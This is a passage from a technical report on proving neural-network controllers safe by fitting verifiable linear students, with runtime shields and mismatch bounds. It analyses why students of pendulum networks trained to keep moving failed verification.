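3. If it doesn't, apply the student's action in the current state instead.

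The run starts inside the invariant, which contains no unsafe states. At each step, the shield applies the network's action only if it has checked that the next state is also inside. Otherwise it applies the student's action, and the *Induction* condition guarantees that the next state is inside. The run therefore stays safe, regardless of how large the network is or how bad its actions are.

The guarantee applies to the network and student combined, and how often the shield overrides the network depends on the network's behaviour. In the one-variable example with the student u = −0.6x, the interval from −1 to 1 is an invariant. The teacher that jumps between 0.9 and −0.9 stays inside it, so the shield never intervenes, even though the student behaves nothing like this teacher. The teacher that jumps to 1.1 and −1.1 always proposes a state outside the interval. The shield therefore replaces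 every action with the student's, and the system comes to rest as it would under the student alone.

Zhu and colleagues first tested the shield on the pendulum with the 90° limits, where it never intervened. They then lowered the limits to 30° for the angle and 30° per second for the angular velocity, kept the same network, and fitted and verified a new student. In 1000 runs of 5000 steps, the unshielded network entered the unsafe region 41 times. The shield prevented all 41 violations and overrode 414 of the 5 million decisions (0.008%), or about ten for each violation.

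Other benchmarks needed far more overrides, as a selection from Zhu and colleagues' results shows. Each row covers 1000 runs of 5000 steps.

| Benchmark | Failures without shield | Overrides with shield | Steps to steady state, shielded network | Steps to steady state, student alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 23° limit | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
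| Eight-car platoon | 40 | 1,080 | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The shielded network reached a steady state faster than the student in all fifteen benchmarks, which is the main argument for keeping the network.

The oscillator, with 18 state variables, is the hardest case. Under its network's control, the system often moved back and forth across the safety limit. The shield overrode 1.9% of all decisions and added 21% to the running time, compared with less than 10% in the other benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues found that 74% of the overrides prevented an unsafe decision, and the other 24,000 or so were unnecessary. They attribute the unnecessary overrides to the fitting objective's penalty for unsafe states, which makes the student safer but less similar to the network when the network makes many unsafe decisions.

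But they blame the high number of overrides mainly on the networks. In the eight-car platoon, the network tended to propose another unsafe action right after each correction, so the shield had to intervene several times in a row before the cars reached a state the network could handle. Every state in which the shield intervened was unsafe for the network.

A small invariant can also cause unnecessary overrides, because the shield rejects any predicted state outside it, including states from which the network would have recovered. In a separate test on the pendulum, Zhu and colleagues raised the degree of the barrier polynomial from 4 to 8, which allows larger invariants, and overrides fell from 40,542 to 30,787. For the self-driving car, overrides fell by only 4%, while the added running time rose from 7% to 27% because the shield evaluates the polynomial at every step.

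All of this depends on the stepped model, with its known equations of motion and bounded disturbances. The shield uses the model both in the proof and in every prediction. It has to check every next state that the disturbance allows, not just a single predicted state. For example, the invariant might end at 0.9 and the predicted next state might be 0.89. If a gust then adds 0.05, the state lands outside the invariant and the proof no longer covers it.

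The bounds may be uncertain. Zhu and colleagues assume that one can estimate them by fitting a normal distribution to observed disturbances. A normal distribution has no largest value, so a bound obtained this way holds only with some probability, and the safety guarantee holds only with that same probability.

A change in the system also requires a new proof. When Zhu and colleagues added 0.3 kg to the pendulum's mass, a larger network trained on the lighter pendulum failed 77 times in 1000 runs. They fitted and verified a new student in under ten minutes, whereas training a network of that size took at least 25 minutes. The new shield prevented the failures by overriding the network 8,748 times.

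### Treating the difference as a disturbance

A proof about the student can also cover the network without a shield, if the two are close enough in action. Write the network's action as

N(x) = Kx + e(x),

where e(x) is the mismatch, the amount by which the network's action differs from the student's in state x. The network's closed loop is then

x′ = (A + BK)x + Be(x) + w.

The network's loop is the student's loop with an additional disturbance Be(x). If the student's proof holds for every disturbance up to a certain size, and the mismatch stays below that size at every state in the invariant, the same invariant proves the network safe.

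The one-variable system again serves as an illustration, with no disturbance besides the mismatch. The candidate invariant is the interval from −1 to 1.

| Student | Its loop with the mismatch | Largest tolerated mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.6x | x′ = 0.5x + e | 0.5 |
| u = −0.15x | x′ = 0.95x + e | 0.05 |
| u = −0.1x | x′ = x + e | none |

From any state in the interval, u = −0.6x leads to a state of at most 0.5 in absolute value, which leaves room for a mismatch of 0.5. With u = −0.15x, there is room for only 0.05, and a constant mismatch of 0.06 would push the state towards 1.2, past the limit. With u = −0.1x, the state never shrinks, so errors add up. A constant mismatch of 0.01 takes the system from 0 past 1 in 101 steps, although the student by itself is safe.

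Whether the student's proof covers the network therefore depends as much on how strongly the student's loop pulls the state back as on how well the student imitates the network. A network that applies −0.15x differs from the student u = −0.6x by up to 0.45. The student imitates this network poorly, but its proof still covers the network because the proof tolerates a difference of 0.5.

The same calculation works for the linear pendulum under u = −20η − 2ω, whose invariant is the ellipse 12η² + 2ηω + ω² ≤ 6000. Let r be the square root of the left-hand side, so the ellipse is the set of states where r ≤ 77.46. Without a mismatch, each step reduces r by at least 0.65%, which is 0.505 at the edge. A mismatch e changes the angular velocity by 0.01e per step, which adds at most 0.01|e| to r. No step leaves the ellipse as long as the mismatch stays below 50° per second squared, roughly the acceleration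 that gravity causes at a lean of 5°. The student's actions reach about 450 within the ellipse, so the network's action may differ from the student's by up to about 11% of the student's largest action.

Often the mismatch is small near the upright position and grows with the distance from it. The robustness condition that Havens and Hu add to their fitting problem suits these cases. It rests on the small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability as long as an unknown effect is at most a certain multiple of the signal that drives it. In the one-variable example, the loop stays stable if the mismatch is always less than 0.5 times the state for u = −0.6x, or less than 0.05 times the state for u = −0.15x. Fitting a student under such a condition builds in tolerance for the mismatch. Havens and Hu caution that this can bias the fit if the teacher isn't robust.

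### Finding out how large the mismatch is

The bound must hold in every state of the invariant, so finding the largest mismatch among sampled states isn't enough. For ReLU networks, a solver can compute the true maximum. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) describes each unit by a few linear inequalities and a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The solver then searches over all states and on-off patterns for the largest difference between the network and a baseline controller.

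Schwan and colleagues use model predictive control as the baseline, which plans the next actions by solving an optimisation problem at every step. It is known to be stable but is slow to compute, so the network is trained to imitate it quickly. If the largest difference between the network's output and the baseline's is within the disturbances that the baseline tolerates, the network is stable too. The method also works for baselines made of linear pieces, so a single linear controller qualifies. A second test checks stability conditions directly.

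The on-off variables make the problem hard to solve. The network that Zhu and colleagues trained for the 23° pendulum would need 440 of them if all its hidden units are ReLU units. Solvers can rule out most combinations without trying them, but the worst-case solving time grows exponentially with the number of units.

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, want to reuse a safety proof when a newer network replaces an older one. They require that the two controllers' actions differ by at most Lδ + ε whenever the states differ by at most δ. Similar actions in the same state aren't enough, because the two systems are in different states after one step. They check the requirement by merging both networks into one that outputs the differences in state and action, and passing it to an existing verification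 tool.

L and ε give a limit on how far apart the two systems can be after k steps. If the current distance is d, the next is at most (‖A‖ + ‖B‖L)d + ‖B‖ε, where the double bars denote a matrix's norm. This limit levels off over time if the factor in brackets is below 1, and otherwise grows without bound.

Habeeb and colleagues tested two versions of a rocket-landing model, with factors of 0.901 and 1.101. After 10 steps, their formula gives an upper limit on the distance of 1.3 for the first version and 3.2 for the second. After 100 steps, the limits are about 2 and about 30,000, and the second is useless for a rocket that starts at a height of 60. The actual distances in their simulations were always smaller than the limits.

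The formula is loose because it adds the effect of the dynamics to the effect of the controller, even when the controller counteracts the dynamics. In the one-variable example with u = −0.6x, the factor is 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, so after 10 steps the limit is 287ε. The true distance cannot exceed 2ε, because the student's loop halves any deviation at each step. For a system that is unstable without control, such as the pendulum, the formula always grows without bound. The disturbance argument gives a tighter limit because it uses the matrix A + BK, in which the two effects partly cancel.

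Geng and colleagues deal with networks too large for either approach. The controllers take camera images as input, and existing tools can't verify a closed loop with thousands of inputs. Geng and colleagues therefore train small neural students that read the physical state directly, compute the students' reachable sets, and enlarge those sets by an estimate of the discrepancy between the students and the original controller.

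The estimate uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how the discrepancies are distributed. They divide the starting states into small regions and, in each, run the network and the student from 60 random starts, recording the largest discrepancy in each run. The bound for a region is the 58th smallest of these 60 values. A run from a new random start in that region then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the bound.

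On an inverted pendulum, the method using trajectory discrepancies and a single student verified 47% of the starting regions that simulations had shown to be safe. With four students, each responsible for part of the starting states, it verified 79%. Using action discrepancies instead verified only 6% with one student and 41% with four, because the enlarged range of actions enters the calculation again at every step. A purely statistical method without any student verified 66%, more than either method did with a single student. Depending on the method, between 98.8% and 100% of the regions declared safe were safe in simulation.

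Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification. A bound that holds for 95% of random starts still allows rare starts with a larger discrepancy, which a safety proof is supposed to rule out. Their reachable sets also cover only a limited number of steps.

A mismatch bound can fail even when the network is safe. The teacher that jumps between 0.9 and −0.9 never leaves the permitted interval, but its action differs from that of u = −0.6x by up to 1.4, nearly three times what the student's proof allows. Measuring the mismatch more precisely can't help, because the two controllers actually behave differently. The shield can still use the student's proof if someone has found a student that can be proved safe.

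## What happened when the network was trained for more than safety

The hypothesis that the linear student can keep a system safe even where it performs poorly implies both that a safe linear controller exists and that imitating the network leads to it. Zhu and colleagues see an advantage in using the network as a guide, because this confines the search to controllers whose actions are close to the network's. This shortens the search if one of those controllers is safe, but if none is, imitation leads away from the safe controllers, even if many exist elsewhere.

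### Benchmarks that reward settling down

Zhu and colleagues measured performance by the number of steps the system took to reach a steady state. This measure makes sense only for a system that settles, and settling does not conflict with safety. A pendulum at rest upright is far from all its limits, and so is a car in the middle of its lane. If a network brings the system to rest, a student that copies it will tend to do the same, and a control loop that pulls the state strongly back toward the resting point is the easiest kind to prove safe.

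Even under these favourable conditions, one linear controller was enough in only eleven of the fifteen benchmarks. The other four needed two to four linear controllers, each covering part of the state space.

The benchmarks therefore didn't test the hypothesis on a network trained to keep moving. Zhu and colleagues' example of the robot that could stand up but not walk efficiently does involve movement, but Mania and colleagues, among others, got better results from linear controllers. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found linear controllers competitive with neural networks on most of six tasks. In the same paper, controllers that take a weighted sum of fixed nonlinear functions of the state beat earlier results on five of the six.

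High rewards on these tasks may overstate how well the robots walk. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that linear feedback is enough to control the simulated robots, but suggests that the resulting gaits may exploit approximations in the simulator. A physical robot gives better evidence. Krishna, Castillo and colleagues (2022) got the two-legged robot Digit to walk on slopes, stairs and outdoor ground with a linear policy that has only 13 learned parameters. But this policy only adjusts the shape of the ellipses along which the feet travel, so it doesn't have to produce the repeating motion itself. A second controller keeps the torso and ankles at the right angles.

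*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Random Search* (2020) reports reasonable performance for linear policies trained by imitation on simulated locomotion tasks, except for a four-legged robot and a humanoid, where they were not competitive within a reasonable training time. However, high reward on a locomotion task does not prove that a controller is safe, and these policies were trained by a different method from distillation.

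### Two rewards for one pendulum

Xiong and Jagannathan tested distillation on a network trained to keep a pendulum moving. The pendulum starts within 18° of upright, with an angular velocity of at most 18° per second. It is unsafe if it tilts more than 90° from upright or swings faster than 90° per second in either direction. They trained neural controllers for it under two rewards.

The first reward covers only safety. With the angle η and angular velocity ω in radians, each step earns

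r_safe = min(π/2 − |η|, 0) + min(π/2 − |ω|, 0).

Each term is zero while its variable is within the limit of π/2, which is 90°. Beyond the limit, the term is the negative of the excess. The reward is therefore zero in every safe state, whether the pendulum is upright and still or swinging widely.

The second reward is r_safe + r_live, where

r_live = 1 if |ω| > 0.1, and 0 otherwise.

The threshold of 0.1 radians per second is about 5.7° per second, so even slow movement earns the full point. For systems with more variables, r_live counts how many of the chosen variables exceed their thresholds. Xiong and Jagannathan count variables, rather than adding up their speeds, so that no single variable dominates the total. In both settings, later steps count for less in training.

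They call the movement objective "liveness", but in formal methods a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a program answering every request. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. No finite run can violate a liveness property, since the good event may still come. The pendulum's movement reward instead scores each step, so a run of any length can score badly. Movement is also only a preference, since the network can trade it against safety during training and the verifier doesn't check whether a student moves at all.

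### From 35 verified students to none

For each reward, Xiong and Jagannathan distilled 50 linear controllers and tried to prove them safe with Zhu and colleagues' verification tool.

| Reward used to train the network | Students fitted | Students proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 50 | 35 |
| Safety and movement | 50 | 0 |

Both rows report attempts to prove safety alone. In the second row, no student of a movement-trained network could be proved safe, even though the proof did not require the student to move.

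Xiong and Jagannathan conclude that when both properties matter, "safety verification becomes significantly more challenging". This could be because no safe linear controller exists for this task, because imitation fails to find one, or, as the wording suggests, because the verifier fails to prove that a safe one is safe.

The first row of the table rules out the first explanation. Whether a linear controller is safe depends on the dynamics, the starting states and the limits, and the reward used to train a network changes none of these. Any of the 35 controllers proved safe in the first setting would therefore be safe in the second. A designer with a movement-trained network could use one of them as a shield, although it might override the network often.

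Linear controllers can therefore keep this pendulum safe, as Zhu and colleagues supposed. The failure came in distilling the network into one. The counts don't show whether the 50 students were unsafe or just not proved safe. The next section answers part of this question using the mathematics of linear loops.

### How the movement reward treats unsafe states

The network itself may have been unsafe, because the two terms of the second reward can offset each other. A network may therefore get a higher total reward by breaking a limit than by standing still.

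The paper's overview of the test also gives a different formula for the movement term. In the overview, the term is the pendulum's angular speed |ω| at every step, while in the appendix on the test it is a fixed reward for exceeding the threshold. Both places report the same counts, so it's unclear which formula produced them. The table compares the rewards per step in five states.

| State | Safety only | Safety + threshold | Safety + speed |
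|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, at rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upright, 45° per second | 0 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Upright, 80° per second | 0 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Upright, 120° per second (unsafe) | −0.52 | 0.48 | 1.57 |
| Leaning 100°, 45° per second (unsafe) | −0.17 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

With either movement term, both unsafe states score higher than resting upright. Under the threshold formula, a fast pendulum scores higher than one at rest until its speed exceeds about 147° per second.

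The speed formula is worse. Above the velocity limit of 90° per second, each additional unit of speed adds one unit to the movement term and subtracts one from the safety term, so the total stays at 1.57, the highest reward possible in a single step. Training on this formula therefore pushes a network towards the limit, and exceeding the limit doesn't reduce its reward. If the network's students resembled it closely, the verifier was right not to prove them safe.

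The threshold formula, by contrast, can be satisfied safely. With no disturbance and no limit on torque, a controller could keep the round-number pendulum from the first section moving at 10° per second in its current direction until it leans 45°, then reverse its motion within one time step. The pendulum would travel from side to side in about nine seconds and never come near either limit. The controller would earn the full point at every step from the second on. A neural network can approximate this rule closely, since it only needs a sharp change of action where the pendulum turns round. A network trained for movement could therefore, in principle, be perfectly safe on this pendulum.

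Xiong and Jagannathan don't report how their networks behaved. Simulating the networks without a student, as Zhu and colleagues did for their fifteen benchmarks, would have shown whether they broke the limits, and how fast and how widely they made the pendulum swing. If the networks were safe, the failure would be evidence against linear imitation, but if they were unsafe, much of the failure would be due to the reward formula.

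### How far the counts generalise

If the students are independent, the difference between the settings is too large to be due to chance. If the reward made no difference, all 35 successes would fall in the first group with a probability of about 2 in a million billion.

The rates themselves are less certain. With 35 successes out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to 82%. With none out of 50, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, because at that rate all 50 students would go unproved in one test out of twenty. A designer who kept refitting at a 5.8% success rate would need 17 attempts on average to get one verified student, which is slow but feasible for a pendulum. The test therefore doesn't show that distillation from movement-trained networks can never work.

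These calculations assume that the students are independent, which depends on how many networks they were distilled from. Xiong and Jagannathan give the number of students for each reward but not the number of networks. If there was one network per reward, the 50 students show how much the result varies between fits to the same network, but not how much it varies between networks. For example, if 30% of movement-trained networks led to students that could be proved safe, a test with a single network would still have a 70% chance of finding no verified student.

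Networks trained under the same reward can differ a great deal. Mania and colleagues concluded from many repeated runs that the usual ways of estimating how much data a training method needs are inadequate. *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* predicts similar variability from all methods that learn by trial and error without a model of the system. Repeating the pendulum test with, for example, ten networks per reward and five students per network would use the same number of students as the original test and give much better evidence about the effect of the reward.

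The description of the test also names the verification tool but omits the fitting procedure, the degree of the barrier polynomial and the time limit, all of which affect how often a proof succeeds. The degree alone can determine whether a proof succeeds, as it did for Zhu and colleagues' pendulum. The description doesn't break down the failed attempts either. Any student that exceeded a limit in simulation would have been shown to be unsafe, and the rest might have been proved safe with a better verifier.

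The size of the disturbance matters even more. In the pendulum model that Xiong and Jagannathan set out to verify, the disturbance can be up to 0.015 in either direction at each step. If applied to the angle in radians, a constant disturbance of this size moves the rod by 1.5 radians per second. The angle can then stay constant only if the angular velocity is 1.5 radians (86°) per second in the opposite direction, just under the limit of 90° per second. If the angular velocity is also disturbed by this amount, the round-number pendulum can exceed 110° per second under the controller u = −12.05η − 5.87ω. A student like Zhu and colleagues' would then be unsafe, and it would be hard to explain how 35 proofs succeeded. The distillation test probably used a smaller disturbance or none, but its description doesn't make this clear.

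Finally, Xiong and Jagannathan report the comparison between the two rewards only for the pendulum, although they defined movement or other performance objectives for all their benchmarks, including a cart with a pole, a car platoon and a helicopter. Supporting their broader claim, that verification takes more computation as objectives become more complex, would require results from several systems and more than two levels of complexity.

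### What makes an objective complex

Xiong and Jagannathan use "objective complexity" for goals that go beyond safety, such as keeping a system in motion or reaching several targets in a set order. The number of goals does not reliably predict whether distillation will work. A pendulum at rest upright best satisfies all three terms of a reward that penalises lean, speed and torque, but it gets no reward when the only term is a reward for speed.

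Zhu and colleagues' test with limited actions supports this distinction, because imitation still succeeded. The limit restricts how hard the controller may push, but a pendulum at rest upright needs no push, so the limit doesn't conflict with settling.

An objective mismatch therefore exists when the reward doesn't favour behaviour that settles inside the permitted states, because the teacher then learns behaviour that works against what makes a safety proof possible. One can check for a mismatch by comparing the reward the system receives at rest with the highest reward it can receive while staying safe. Both are zero under the safety-only reward. Under the threshold reward, the pendulum receives 0 at rest and up to 1 per step in motion.

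A small weight on movement doesn't remove the mismatch, because the safety reward is zero in every permitted state and so doesn't favour one safe behaviour over another. If movement earned 0.01 per step instead of 1, a pendulum that kept moving within its limits would still outscore one at rest. The smaller weight could make the network safer by reducing the incentive to break a limit. A penalty that grows with the lean and the speed could outweigh the movement term and make rest the best choice again.

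A system can be moving in the everyday sense and still count as settled. A car platoon can drive at a constant speed for hours, but its controller measures the distances between the cars and how far they are from their targets. These variables stay constant when the cars keep the right distances. The pendulum's reward, by contrast, encourages change in the angle, which is one of the variables the proof is about. The angle has to keep changing while staying within 90° of upright, so the pendulum has to reverse direction repeatedly.

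The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, that any additional reward term makes distillation harder. A third group of students, distilled from a network rewarded for safety and low torque, would have distinguished them. Many of those students should be verifiable if the conflict with settling is what matters, but few should be if the number of reward terms is.

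## Why a linear copy of a swinging controller resists proof

Xiong and Jagannathan say that distillation only works well when the network's objective is aligned with the safety objective, but they don't explain how a mismatch causes the failure. This report derives the explanation below from the mathematics of linear loops. It can't be confirmed from their published counts, which don't include the students' gains.

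The derivation uses a slower pendulum than before, with g/l = 1, or a rod about ten metres long. For small leans, the pendulum's angular acceleration is η + u, with angles in radians. The limits are the same as in the distillation test, 1.57 radians (90°) for the angle and 1.57 radians per second for the angular velocity. Time is continuous except where a time step is mentioned.

### A robustly safe linear loop comes to rest

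Take a linear loop x′ = Mx + w, where the disturbance w can take any value within fixed bounds, in either direction, at every step. For each eigenvalue λ of M there is a weighted sum z of the state variables, called a mode, that changes independently of the others:

z′ = λz + v,

where v is the part of the disturbance that acts on this mode. If |λ| is below 1, z never grows beyond a fixed bound, which is the largest v divided by 1 − |λ| when z starts at zero. If |λ| is 1 or more, a disturbance that always pushes z further in the direction it is already going makes z grow without limit.

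A linear loop therefore stays bounded under such disturbances only if all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value, provided the disturbances reach every mode. A push that changes only the pendulum's velocity reaches both modes, because the velocity feeds into the angle.

A loop with such eigenvalues comes to rest when nothing disturbs it, even if the controller includes a constant term. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011) notes that under a controller of this form, such a system goes to a steady state. For a pendulum, that means a constant angle, so it doesn't move. No linear controller can therefore be safe under every allowed disturbance and also keep the pendulum moving when nothing disturbs it.

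Without disturbances, there is an exception. On the round-number pendulum with 0.01-second steps, the controller u = −20η − 0.1ω gives eigenvalues with an absolute value of exactly 1, so the pendulum swings forever at constant amplitude. From the starting states of the distillation test, it reaches about 19° and 60° per second, well within the limits. But this requires a velocity gain of exactly −0.1, since the swing slowly grows at −0.09 and slowly dies out at −0.11. Even with the exact gain, small pushes timed to the swing eventually drive the pendulum past its limits.

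A nonlinear controller can't keep the pendulum moving at every instant either, because the pendulum stops briefly whenever it reverses direction. In a sinusoidal swing with a top speed of 0.8 radians per second, the speed is below the reward's threshold of 0.1 about 8% of the time. The movement objective can therefore require movement only between reversals, which a nonlinear controller can provide safely.

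### A network can hold a steady swing

In a linear loop, doubling the initial state of an undisturbed run exactly doubles its state at every later time. The loop therefore cannot shrink a swing that is too large back to its usual size while also enlarging one that is too small.

A nonlinear controller can do both. Consider

u = −2η + (1 − η²/0.16)ω,

which gives the pendulum the angular acceleration −η + (1 − η²/0.16)ω. The first term pulls the rod back towards upright. The second pushes in the direction of motion while the lean is below 0.4 radians, and against it when the lean is larger. Small swings therefore grow and large ones shrink, until the pendulum follows a single repeating cycle. This is the van der Pol oscillator, a standard example of a system that sustains its own oscillation.

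The cycle has an amplitude of 0.80 radians (46°) and a top speed of 1.07 radians per second (61° per second). All starting states in the distillation test lie inside it, and an undisturbed run that starts inside can't cross it, so the loop is safe. The pendulum keeps swinging from every starting state except upright and at rest. If a small push moves it off the cycle, less than 1% of the deviation remains after one full swing back and forth, so the loop also tolerates small, continual disturbances.

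A neural network can approximate this formula closely over the range of states that matters, but a linear student can't.

### The fit removes the damping

Suppose someone records this controller, or any other that makes the pendulum repeat the same swing, and fits a linear student by least squares. For generality, let the pendulum have friction b, so that its acceleration is gravity's contribution − bω + u. The student's gains k₁ and k₂ are the values that minimise the average of (N − k₁η − k₂ω)² over one full cycle, where N is the teacher's action.

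At the best fit, the remaining error has no correlation with the velocity, which means that the average of (N − k₁η − k₂ω)ω is zero. The average of ηω is also zero, because ηω is the rate of change of η²/2 and the angle returns to its starting value. This leaves

k₂ = average of Nω / average of ω².

The product Nω is the power that the controller supplies to the pendulum, per unit of inertia. After a full cycle the pendulum has the same energy as at the start, so the controller must have supplied exactly what friction removed. The average of Nω therefore equals b times the average of ω², and

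k₂ = b.

The student's velocity term, +bω, cancels the friction term, −bω, so the student's loop has no damping. The derivation assumes only that the swing repeats, so it applies to every waveform and to the real gravity term, which contains a sine. The teacher keeps its swing steady by pushing at small leans and braking at large ones. These effects cancel over a cycle, so the student's velocity gain reflects neither.

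For the van der Pol teacher there is no friction, and the fitted student is exactly u = −2η. The closed-loop acceleration is then −η, so the system swings with a period of 6.3 seconds at whatever amplitude its initial state gives it.

A weak disturbance can make this student unsafe. Suppose a push always acts in the direction of motion and changes the acceleration by 0.01, about as much as gravity does at a lean of 0.6°. The push shifts the centre of each half-swing by 0.01 radians, which adds 0.02 radians to the amplitude. Starting from the teacher's amplitude of 0.8, the pendulum leaves its safe range after 39 half-swings, or about two minutes. Even starting upright and at rest, it leaves after 79. The student is therefore unsafe from every starting state, so restricting the proof to fewer starting states would not help.

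A very small amount of damping would prevent this. With the student u = −2η − 0.1ω, the same pushes can build up a swing of at most 0.13 radians from rest. Fitting still produces u = −2η instead of this safe controller, because the safe controller's average squared difference from the teacher is just 1% larger on the teacher's cycle.

In a model with time steps, the cancellation is slightly inexact. With steps of 0.01 seconds, the fitted velocity gain is about −0.015 instead of 0. Of this, −0.01 only offsets the growth that Euler's method adds, and the rest shrinks the swing by about 0.25% per second. The student would be safe without disturbances, but timed pushes of 0.01 could still build a swing of about 2.5 radians.

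### Recordings of a growing swing

The result is worse if the data include swings smaller than the teacher's steady cycle, because the teacher adds energy to them. For sinusoidal swings of amplitude A and frequency 1, the fitted velocity gain is 1 − A²/0.64, while the angle gain stays at −2.

| Amplitude of the recorded swings | Fitted velocity gain | Student's loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.94 | swings grow very fast |
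| 0.4 | +0.75 | swings grow fast |
| 0.8 | 0 | swings keep their amplitude |
| 1.0 | −0.56 | swings die out |

The student fitted at amplitude 0.4 is u = −2η + 0.75ω. Released at rest from 0.4 radians, it exceeds the velocity limit after 4.3 seconds, even without any disturbance. The teacher's push at this amplitude is sensible because it stops as the swing grows, but a linear student keeps pushing however large the swing gets.

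The recordings will include small swings, because the starting states of the distillation test all lie inside the teacher's cycle. If a recording covers the growth as well as the steady swing, the same energy calculation gives a velocity gain larger than the one that cancels friction. The excess is approximately the energy the pendulum gained during the recording divided by the integral of ω². For a 50-second recording that starts from a swing of 0.3 radians, the excess averages about +0.02. Under a student with this gain, the swing grows almost unnoticeably at first, but from 0.3 radians it leaves the safe range after about three minutes.

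This bias resolves an objection to the energy argument. If the distillation test had no disturbance, a student with any damping would be safe and easy to prove safe. If the students' velocity gains were scattered randomly around zero, about half the students would be damped, and the chance that none of fifty was damped would be about one in 10¹⁵. Recordings that start with small swings would instead shift all the gains towards values that make the swings grow. If the test had disturbances, the missing damping alone could explain the failures.

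### How far the penalty for unsafe states helps

The calculations so far assume ordinary least squares on the teacher's recordings. Zhu and colleagues instead score each candidate controller on its own rollouts and subtract a large penalty for every unsafe state. Both changes can counteract the loss of damping.

The penalty removes students that diverge quickly, such as the one with a velocity gain of +0.75, but can miss those that diverge slowly. On the example pendulum, a rollout from the outermost starting states reaches an unsafe state within five seconds only if the velocity gain is above about +0.5, and within 50 seconds only if it is above about +0.05. But to stay safe indefinitely under timed pushes of 0.01, a student needs a velocity gain of about −0.008 or lower. Any student with a gain between −0.008 and +0.05 would therefore pass the 50-second rollouts without being robustly safe.

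Adding random disturbances to the rollouts would hardly narrow this gap. If each step's push is drawn independently between −0.01 and 0.01, the pushes mostly cancel and typically change the swing by about 0.004 radians after 50 seconds. Pushes timed to the swing change it by about 0.3 radians in the same time, and a safety proof has to cover those too.

Scoring a student on its own states may help more than the penalty does. Near the upright position at rest, the van der Pol teacher's action is close to zero, and so is a linear student's. A student that settles there soon adds almost nothing to its error, even though it behaves nothing like the teacher. Released at rest from 0.3 radians and run for 50 seconds, the damped student u = −2η − ω accumulates less than a tenth of the squared difference that u = −2η does. A search with long rollouts should therefore find a damped student, which is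 easy to prove safe. With three-second rollouts, however, the student u = −2η + 0.4ω, whose swings grow, scores better than the damped one.

The full procedure of Zhu and colleagues would therefore probably succeed with this teacher if the rollouts were long enough. A network trained on the threshold reward may be harder to copy. That reward is zero at speeds below 0.1 radians per second, so training favours strong actions that get a slow pendulum moving. A linear student's action is close to zero near rest, so a student that settled there would differ from such a network at every step and keep losing points.

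Whether this happened in the distillation test depends on the rollout length, the penalty size and the network's actions near rest, and Xiong and Jagannathan report none of these. The energy argument is therefore a strong explanation for failures of ordinary least squares, but only a possible one for their fifty students.

### Three readings of the failure

Distillation may yield no verifiable linear controller because no safe linear controller exists, because imitation misses the safe ones, or because the verifier fails to prove that a safe student is safe.

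The first reading is false for safety alone, because the safety-only network's students were verified, as were the linear controllers that Xiong and Jagannathan computed directly from the dynamics. The reading becomes true if the controller must also keep the pendulum moving by itself under persistent disturbances, because a robustly safe linear loop comes to rest. But the verifier never checked for movement, so this incompatibility affects the failed proofs only indirectly, because the student is fitted to copy the teacher's movement.

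Other systems may have no safe controller at all. *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) derives conditions under which no controller can keep a linear system with limited actions inside a target set. The one-variable pendulum from the first section, η′ = 1.1η + 0.1u + w, shows how this can happen. If gusts reach 1° per step and the action can't exceed 10, the strongest correction only just offsets the strongest gust, so any lean can grow by 10% per step under either a linear or a neural controller.

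Independent evidence shows that imitation can miss safe controllers even when the teacher only tries to bring the system to rest. Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, fitted linear controllers to noisy demonstrations on random systems with four state variables and two inputs. The teacher used a stabilising linear controller, so a good student certainly existed. With few demonstrations, plain fitting sometimes produced a student with infinite long-run cost, meaning that its loop was unstable. Some of the unverified students in the distillation test may have failed in this way, especially the 15 whose teacher was trained for safety alone.

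The proof could also fail because of the verifier. Zhu and colleagues' condition, as printed, requires that the barrier polynomial E never rise, which is impossible under persistent disturbances that reach every mode. The set where E ≤ 0 is bounded, so E has a lowest value there. From a state with this value, E may not rise under any allowed disturbance, so every possible next state must have the same value. After a few steps, the possible states fill a whole region. A polynomial that is constant on a region is constant everywhere, so E can't separate safe states from unsafe ones.

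Taken literally, this condition would make the verifier reject every student in such a setting, even the safest. But Zhu and colleagues verified a lane-keeping controller while treating the curvature of the road as a disturbance, so their tool presumably uses a weaker condition there. The tool also proved most of the safety-only students safe on the same pendulum. If both groups had the same settings, the students themselves must have differed, so the verifier alone can't explain the difference in results. The verifier could still have failed to prove the safety of students that were safe by a small margin.

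### Measurements that would separate imitation from verification

The first check is to compute the eigenvalues of A + BK for every student, which requires only the students' gains and the equations of motion. If an eigenvalue has an absolute value of 1 or more and the disturbances persist, the student is unsafe and imitation is at fault. A short simulation with pushes timed to the swing would confirm this by producing a violation.

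If the energy argument is right, the movement-trained students' eigenvalues should have absolute values very close to 1 or above it, while those of the verified students should be clearly below 1. The 15 unverified safety-only students would be a useful comparison, because their teacher was not trained to keep swinging.

Havens and Hu use an equivalent test. The undisturbed loop is stable exactly when there is a matrix P such that P and P − (A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) both have only positive eigenvalues. Such a P defines ellipses that the loop's state never leaves once inside, but an ellipse that contains all the starting states may overlap the unsafe set.

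One exact method for the stable students doesn't require choosing a polynomial. Wang and Axehill (2026), in *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, compute the largest set of states from which a linear loop always stays within the permitted states despite disturbances. The calculation starts with all permitted states, and each round keeps only those from which every possible next state lies in the set left by the previous round. If a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the exact answer. A student is safe if and only if this set contains every starting state.

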